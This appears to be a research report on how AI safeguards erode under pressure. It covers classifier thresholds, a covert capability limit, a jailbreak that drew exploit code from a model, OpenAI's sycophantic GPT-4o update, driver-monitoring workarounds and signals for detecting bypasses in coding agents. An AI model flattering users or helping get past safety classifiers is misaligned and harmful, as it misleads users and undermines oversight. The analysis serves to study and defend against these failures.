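| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 990 | 40 more |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 500,000 | about 400,000 more |

The wider margin cuts the number of missed harmful requests by 80%, but it also blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If each mistaken block wastes one minute of a user's time, users lose about 167 hours for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be too much to prevent someone from defacing a website, but it would be well worth it if the request could help someone build a biological weapon.

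Providers face pressure to loosen their filters because wrongly blocked requests are easier to notice than prevented harm. People whose harmless requests are blocked know it immediately, and they can complain or move to a competitor. Nobody can point to the harm that the other 40 requests would have done, and the provider may not know which requests those were. With the wider margin, only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, so a manager who reviewed 100 of them at random would have an 82% chance of finding no harmful request and might reasonably doubt that the filter was useful.

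The computer users Herley described made a similar calculation when they ignored security warnings, but an AI provider makes the choice for everyone. The people harmed by a missed cyberattack may not be its customers, so their losses may not appear in its sales figures. Sending blocked requests to a fallback model eases the pressure on the provider because users still get an answer from a capable model, but some pressure remains when they are paying for a better one.

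### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page system card. When a request concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, the system made Fable's answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and had promised to make the safeguard visible, but not to remove the restriction.

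A hidden safeguard can be harder to bypass than a refusal, which shows attackers where the boundary is and lets them try again. An attacker who receives a deliberately poor answer may not realise that anything has been blocked. But honest users can't tell either, so they may rely on the poor answer, and they can't report a false positive that they don't know about. The provider then receives few complaints about individual mistakes, however many its classifier makes, so it has less pressure to loosen the control and less information for correcting it.

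The same secrecy makes the reaction worse once people find out, because they can no longer tell whether a disappointing answer was deliberate. That may be why a restriction on 0.03% of traffic caused more anger than fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions. Many of the critics also worked in AI and had large audiences, so the amount of protest didn't reflect how many people the safeguard affected.

Making the safeguard visible exposed it to the usual pressure to reduce false positives. Anthropic told Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

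### The bypass and the suspension

That same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

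Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early that day in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told it had 90 minutes to take the models down but was given no details of the threat.

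At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its version with fewer safeguards. The controls barred access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

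The 99% figure describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. A new technique, or even a variation on the old one, could get past the classifier much more often. Anthropic also didn't say how many extra false positives the change caused, so outsiders can't weigh them against the improvement. Still, three weeks after launching with a margin that many users already considered too wide, Anthropic had made the cybersecurity classifier stricter.

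### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody disputes that the technique got past the safeguards. The disagreement is about how much it gave an attacker.

The administration based its case on the danger of the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable could be anything but serious (TechSpot, 2026).

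Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. When it tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic added that no provider could make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every provider.

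Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter with nearly 150 signatories, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Stamos had reviewed the research and thought it contained some valid findings but no unique capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Her view was not fully independent, because Anthropic had brought her in to assess Amazon's concerns, but the letter shows that many others shared it.

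The tests on weaker models are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could get the model to do. To find that out, testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a model of this class can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

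Anthropic's rules also lend some support to the government. Anthropic said the bypass reached only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. But when it published a list in July of the uses its classifiers should block, it classed exploit development as high-risk, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk. The demonstration code therefore seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if it was of little practical use to an attacker.

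On the argument that the same standard would stop every release, an administration official told Axios that other models had not reached the level of Mythos. A government could apply a stricter standard to only the most capable model without being inconsistent. But because the demonstrated harm was small, that standard would more easily justify asking for a quick fix than removing the whole model with a few hours' notice. The government may have had other evidence, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would at least give both sides the same terms.

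### Fewer biology blocks

In August, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

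Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as loosening the safeguards, while Anthropic described it as "improving" them. Either word could be right, because the number of fallbacks alone isn't enough to tell whether the classifier became more accurate or more lax.

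Suppose the provider in the invented example starts with the wider margin and wants to block fewer harmless requests. It could keep the same classifier and require stronger signs of danger before blocking, or it could train a new one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably.

| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | 990 | about 500,000 |
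| Same classifier, laxer setting | 950 | about 100,000 |
| Better classifier | 990 | about 100,000 |

Users would see 80% fewer mistaken blocks whether the provider did the difficult research or just moved a threshold. The two options differ in what happens to the 40 harmful requests, which honest users never see. A provider can therefore satisfy its customers equally well with either one, and moving the threshold takes much less work.

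Anthropic says that its classifier got better at distinguishing harmless biology from dual-use work, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The diagram in its announcement also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. Before releasing the new classifier, the company checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how often it caught such research before or after the change. The careful retraining makes a gain in accuracy plausible but doesn't rule out some loss of protection.

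To settle the question, a provider could run both versions on the same harmful requests, none of them used in training. The set should include requests disguised as ordinary research, since these are most likely to get past a narrower margin. It also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. Classifiers with true catch rates of 99% and 95% would miss about one and five of 100 harmful requests, a gap that could easily be luck, but about 10 and 50 of 1,000.

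The definition of "harmful" has to stay fixed as well. If a provider decides that a dual-use topic is acceptable, requests on that topic stop counting as misses, and the catch rate can hold steady or rise while the classifier lets more through. That decision may be correct, because many of Fable 5's original blocks were plainly excessive. But a formal review can also approve a mistake, as when NASA reclassified O-ring damage as acceptable. Scoring the new classifier against the old definitions too would show how much of any improvement came from changing them.

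### When users' approval became a training signal

OpenAI weakened a safeguard less visibly, through the model's training. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was very sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

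OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened. In this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model is trained to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

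Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the update's changes together reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A check can lose its effect while still working exactly as before. Suppose, using invented scores, that an honest answer gets 7 points on the main signal and a flattering one gets 5, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If user ratings count for 25% of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.5 to 5.75. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6. The two answers tie at 40%. The honest answer stays two points ahead on the main signal throughout, so an engineer who inspected only that signal would find nothing wrong.

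The example also shows why testing each change separately may not help. Two new signals, each with a weight of 25% and favouring flattery to the same degree, would look harmless when tested separately but together would tip the balance towards flattery. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its early assessment of the update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

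The safeguard eroded because OpenAI combined millions of small preferences, which users expressed by clicking thumbs-up, and trained the model to satisfy them. Those users weren't trying to loosen a safeguard and had no way of knowing that they were.

### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its automated evaluations of capability and behaviour showed no serious problem, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they missed a model that was too eager to please ordinary people.

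OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new model liked it. This was weak reassurance, because the test relied on user approval, the same kind of evidence that had distorted the training. If users tend to approve of flattery, a second measure of their approval will probably also favor the flattering model.

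Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

A New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees makes the warning sound more specific. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be true, but if staff had already identified the problem, the decision to release the model explains more of the failure than it would if the problem had gone unnoticed, and the missing test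 explains less.

According to four employees, people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new model each day. The rate of return had become an important measure of success for the product team. So the tests failed to detect the flattery and gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release the model.

Users mocked the update's flattery within days of its full release. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

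### What OpenAI changed, and where sycophancy stands in 2026

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates and comment before release, and promised to announce even subtle changes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help more if people tire of flattery than if they keep coming back for it.

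Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems.

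Some users then complained that the safer model was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. Friendliness is hard to separate from flattery, although a friendly tone need not mean more of it. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that models trained to be warm and empathetic were more sycophantic.

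Sycophancy remains a problem across the industry in 2026. Research cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that AI systems giving relationship advice approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. This doesn't show whether ChatGPT is now more or less sycophantic than the version OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI has replaced its default model several times since then, including in August 2026 (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026), and a measurement of one version may not apply to the next.

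Providers can at least measure the problem more easily now. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses a test that counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. Another gives the model the user's beliefs before requiring it to take a side. Providers could run both tests before each release, and neither depends on whether users enjoyed the answer.

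Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models before any such training, but that a later check on OpenAI's early models did not reproduce the result. If some sycophancy comes from the text models first learn from, removing user ratings from training would reduce it but not eliminate it.

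### What the two cases can show about cause

The link between pressure and response is clearest for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Anthropic changed its policy within about a day of the protests and apologised for the choice people had protested against. It is hard to think of another event that would explain the timing.

The biology update followed months of user frustration, but complaints can't be the only reason for it, because Anthropic had promised on launch day to narrow those safeguards, before most users could complain. Complaints may have made the update come sooner or go further. Anthropic's internal targets could help show how much they affected safety. The complaints probably had little effect if Anthropic set a minimum catch rate before the model's launch and waited until the new classifier met it, but they may have had a large effect if it lowered that target in July.

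Anthropic built the new cybersecurity classifier to block the technique Amazon found, but it considered the bypass minor. It might have responded more slowly, or accepted fewer false positives, if the government had not made its product unavailable. The bypass may not fully explain the export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials worried about which foreign organisations could use Mythos. The administration had also fought with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied that this played any part.

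Comparing the two fields within the same model gives slightly better evidence than either history alone. Both classifiers started out too broad, and users complained about both. Anthropic tightened the one that had a widely publicised bypass and relaxed the other. This is consistent with providers responding to whichever kind of mistake has most recently embarrassed them. However, Anthropic had blocked almost all of biology at launch, so that classifier had more room for improvement.

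Neither case shows how often providers give in to such pressure. Both became public because something went visibly wrong or because the company chose to announce a change. A provider that lowers a threshold without announcing it may leave no public trace, and one that keeps a strict filter despite customers' complaints rarely makes the news. Much of the detail also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had an incentive to present their decisions as reasonable or their mistakes as honest.

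OpenAI could test its explanation more directly than anyone can test the Fable 5 story. It could repeat the April training without the user ratings, then with the ratings but without the other changes, and measure sycophancy in each version. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI reported no such comparison and said only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

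## Driver assistance as a longer record of defeated controls

Anthropic and OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about their own safeguards. Cars with partial automation have a longer public record, and government investigators compiled a good deal of it. These cars can steer, accelerate and brake on suitable roads, but the driver must keep watching and take over if the system fails. In 2016 a Tesla using one such system, Autopilot, drove under a lorry crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. AgriNews (2023) describes this as the first fatality.

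The main control on human error in these cars is driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is still paying attention.

### How driver monitoring works

The older method uses a sensor that measures the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor in a 2020 Tesla detected no force for a short time, the car displayed a reminder, which the driver could respond to by turning the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added more insistent lights and sounds. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

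The sensor detects the driver's hands but doesn't measure attention. A driver can satisfy it by holding the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with still hands can get a warning. Newer systems therefore add a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. In the Ford system that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined, the first alert came after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds.

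A driver who avoids these checks gains time to answer messages, eat or rest. Responding to a reminder takes only a second, so a driver can have most of that time without disabling anything. Some drivers also use devices that make the car register an attentive driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) notes that these devices are common enough that safety testers check for them.

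### What drivers learn in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on two month-long studies of how drivers adapt to partial automation, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which then relied on the steering-wheel sensor alone.

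The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. As a check for hands on the wheel, the system therefore gave about as many false warnings as correct ones.

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, so a reminder in the fourth week was about 71% less likely to escalate. A carmaker that tracked only escalations might conclude that its drivers had become far more attentive, even though they were triggering more initial reminders.

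But the researchers observed that drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding and how little they had to do. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that carmakers need better safeguards to turn the change into attentive driving.

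The exact percentages are uncertain because the study covered only 14 drivers and 72 escalations. It also measured attention mainly around the reminders, so it can't show how attentive drivers were over the whole month. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot until the next trip did little to deter at least that person.

The other study gave 29 volunteers a Volvo with a similar system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks and compared their behaviour with the system on and off. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which split the volunteers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

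That doesn't prove the new reminders were useless, because the researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove a lot on highways. But the results fit an earlier IIHS study of Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged by the end of a month with the system. Anthropic's paid testers became less attentive within a single coding session, whereas these studies followed people through weeks of ordinary driving.

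### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated the fatal 2016 crash and closed the case without seeking a recall, according to AgriNews. It opened a new investigation in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. NHTSA's closing document for the 2021 investigation, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

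In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the car left the road. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part.

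NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the most direct evidence about drivers' attention. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

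These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. Most of them would not have needed a device to fool the sensor, because it required so little of them. A compliance check would have missed the problem, as it would have at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. In the rival cars it tested, a driver could adjust the steering and the system would then resume, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which discouraged drivers from staying involved. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

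The investigation began with crashes, so it can't show how often drivers using Autopilot noticed a hazard and avoided it, or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous per mile. The crash count is probably too low because Tesla's cars mainly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

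Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, conceding that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to the recall report, which Teslarati quotes, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the automatic steering or used it away from major highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. The exact changes depended on the car's hardware.

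NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or 98.8% of those recalled. Very few recalls of physical parts could reach so many owners, but the figure measures only how many cars received the software.

NHTSA closed the 2021 investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes in remedied cars and worrying results from the agency's first tests. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could readily reverse it. People who find monitoring most annoying are presumably the least likely to opt in, so such a remedy may miss the drivers who need it most. Broad allow rules in coding agents create the same difficulty.

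The 20 crashes NHTSA listed in the four and a half months after the recall don't show whether the remedy helped. They average between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month for the 216 crashes NHTSA counted in the same three categories in the year to August 2023. But NHTSA needed only enough cases to justify an inquiry, so it may not have listed every crash after the recall. Cars also received the update at different times, and NHTSA didn't say how many miles they had driven with it.

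PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the cabin camera could not see the driver, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The improvement seems to have depended on the camera, at least for the timing of warnings. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to this inquiry.

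### What Tesla has tightened and loosened

Tesla now uses the cabin camera to track drivers' eyes, which is a stricter check than the steering-wheel sensor alone. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also promised to relax the monitoring, particularly for Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that handles traffic signals and lane changes but still needs constant supervision. A Twitter user proposed that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of experience should stop getting alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into it (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*).

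The proposal treats experience as evidence of attention, although the IIHS studies found that several groups of drivers became less attentive with experience. Ten thousand miles without a crash might show that the software is good, but it is little evidence of whether the driver would notice a rare failure.

In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text within a month or two, after looking at safety statistics. Asked in December whether the latest version allowed it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reports that safety experts considered the suggestion illegal. Finding out how much later the warnings now come would require testing the cars. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's data only weakly supported its claims about the system's safety.

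By September 2026, NBC News had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on them. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because they include only people someone filmed, but they suggest that the monitoring sometimes fails to stop even extreme inattention.

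Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message in Tesla's cars, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which seemed to encourage tired drivers to use the system. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* lists his questions, including what findings would lead to a recall. NHTSA had two other open investigations of Full Self-Driving, one on poor visibility and one on traffic violations, but they dealt mainly with how the software drives.

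### Cameras miss things too

Better sensors would fix only part of the problem. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets people drive hands-free while a camera watches their eyes. In the San Antonio crash, the driver hit a stationary car after spending four of the last five seconds looking at his own car's central screen. He had glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. Each glance restarted the countdown to the next alert but was too short for him to notice the car ahead.

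Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses a stricter test. It expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. However, Ford's system had already warned him twice in that time, so another warning might not have saved anyone.

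In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight. It recommended that the US require better monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The European Union already requires distraction warnings in new cars, but the US has no equivalent standard.

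### What AI providers lack, and where cars differ

Carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA since July 2021, while reporting duties for AI systems in general are newer and narrower. NHTSA can also demand a company's records, compare them with those of its rivals and test a remedy itself. It still uses these powers. CBT News reports that in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into a software fix by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, for violations around school buses. By contrast, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests to judge its update to Fable 5's biology safeguards.

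Even mandatory reports are hard to compare. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker had reported more than 99. Tesla's cars transmit far more crash data, whereas Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB. A company that looks harder for failures can therefore appear less safe. AI providers would face the same problem if regulators ranked them by the number of bypasses they disclosed.

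Crashes are also much easier to count than the harms an AI system causes. A wrecked car leaves physical evidence, while a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. Miles driven give investigators a rough measure of exposure, but the number of coding sessions is less useful because a session can last two minutes or all night.

The driver's task also differs, because a car keeps moving while its driver decides what to do, whereas a coding agent waits for an answer to an approval prompt. The findings on driver attention therefore probably apply better to people who watch an agent work in bypass mode than to people who approve each step. The drivers in these studies were also seeking convenience, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how attackers would act when bypassing a control to cause harm.

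An AI provider has remedies that a carmaker doesn't. It can put an agent in a sandbox or take away its access to a live database. It can also usually pause the agent safely, while stopping a car in traffic creates a new hazard. But AI products change faster than a regulator can study them. NHTSA took more than two years to finish its second Autopilot investigation, while Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times in two months.

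## Which monitoring signals reveal bypass and erosion

A provider that changes its safeguards every few weeks has to check whether they work using the records that its product and its customers' systems already produce, because an investigation could take two years. Those records are easy to misread, as a carmaker would have done if it had tracked only escalated warnings. Most signals can change for several reasons, and the provider and the deployer each have only part of the information needed to tell those reasons apart.

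### Settings

The most direct evidence of erosion is a setting that someone has changed to loosen a control. Anthropic's documentation page *Monitoring* describes the records an employer can collect from Claude Code. When a user changes permission mode, the software can log the old mode, the new mode and what triggered the change. An employer that counts only these changes could miss sessions that started in bypass mode, so it also needs to know each user's default mode.

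An employer can't interpret a rise in the share of sessions in bypass mode without also knowing how many of those sessions ran in isolated containers.

The number of allow rules is a poor measure of their breadth, since one rule covering every Python program is broader than fifty covering named tests. The share of actions that run without any check would be more informative, but Claude Code's logs make it hard to calculate. When the software approves an action without asking, it records the source of the decision as "config", whether the approval came from a broad allow rule, a company policy, the current permission mode or the tool being harmless. An administrator therefore has to read the settings files to find broad rules.

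When detailed logging is on, the record of a shell command also includes whether the agent asked to run it outside the sandbox. Detailed logs can contain passwords and other secrets, so an employer has to protect the logs too.

Monitoring can also erode, because a developer can turn off part of the export unless an administrator locks the relevant settings. If a team's recorded bypass sessions suddenly fall to zero, the employer should check that it is still receiving the team's other records.

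These exports go to the employer's systems and never to Anthropic, which collects separate telemetry. The provider can therefore compare thousands of customers, but it knows little about how each one works. An employer knows its own setup but can't compare it with those of other customers.

### Reviewer behaviour

Claude Code can also record how long each action waited for a user's decision. Very fast approvals suggest that the user isn't reading, although a familiar command takes only a moment to check. Averages are misleading here. If a developer approves 99 prompts in one second each and leaves another open for ten minutes, the average is about seven seconds. The share of deletions approved in under two seconds would be a better measure of inattention.

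Rejection rates are more useful when an employer splits them by type of action. A developer who often rejects file edits but hasn't rejected a deletion for six months may have seen only sensible deletions, or may be reading the edits and approving everything else unread. Software updates can also change the rate. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as user rejections, and it now records them as automatic decisions. An employer relying on those records could see rejections fall on the day of the update even though developers' behaviour hadn't changed.

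Approvals that get faster during a session may indicate fatigue or just more routine work. Comparing a person's early and late answers to the same type of prompt helps tell the two apart.

### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose that one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous and that users have no other reason to reject a prompt. A perfect reviewer would then have an approval rate of 99.98%, only 0.02 percentage points below that of a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

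Real users also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger, which makes the difference even harder to see. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts, or 150 of every 5,000. At the same danger rate of one in 5,000, a perfect reviewer who rejected 150 prompts would find only one of them dangerous. If this reviewer stopped noticing danger but kept rejecting the other 149, the approval rate would rise from 97% to 97.02%.

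To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, an employer would need to compare about 11 million prompts from before it with 11 million from after. A team of 150 developers, each answering 100 prompts a day, would take about six years to answer all 22 million.

A sudden change in the approval rate is worth investigating because it may follow a new model or a new default, but it can't be used to tell whether users are catching the prompts that matter.

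### Responses to blocks

How users respond when a control blocks them can help distinguish a false positive from an attempted bypass. A user who rephrases a refused request may be explaining a legitimate purpose or hiding a harmful one. Kasneci and Kasneci describe attackers who use refusals as hints and spread a harmful goal over several turns that each look harmless, so a reviewer needs to see the whole sequence. By default, the employer's logs from Claude Code contain the length of each prompt but not its text, so a reviewer can see that a user tried again but not what changed.

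A switch to a weaker model can be a workaround, but it may also be automatic. Claude Code can mark refusals that led to an automatic fallback, so an employer can distinguish them from refusals after which the user switched models. Users may also switch deliberately for innocent reasons, such as a lower price. Repeated switches right after refusals are more suspicious, especially if the user then resends the same request.

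Moving to another account is harder to detect. The employer may see only that someone's usage has stopped, which also happens when a project ends. The provider may be able to link the accounts by matching payment details or devices, but colleagues who share an office network can look like one person with many accounts.

No provider appears to have published how often users rephrase after a refusal or how often the second attempt succeeds. Without that baseline, a provider can't tell whether a given level of rephrasing is unusual.

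### Blocks, appeals and misses

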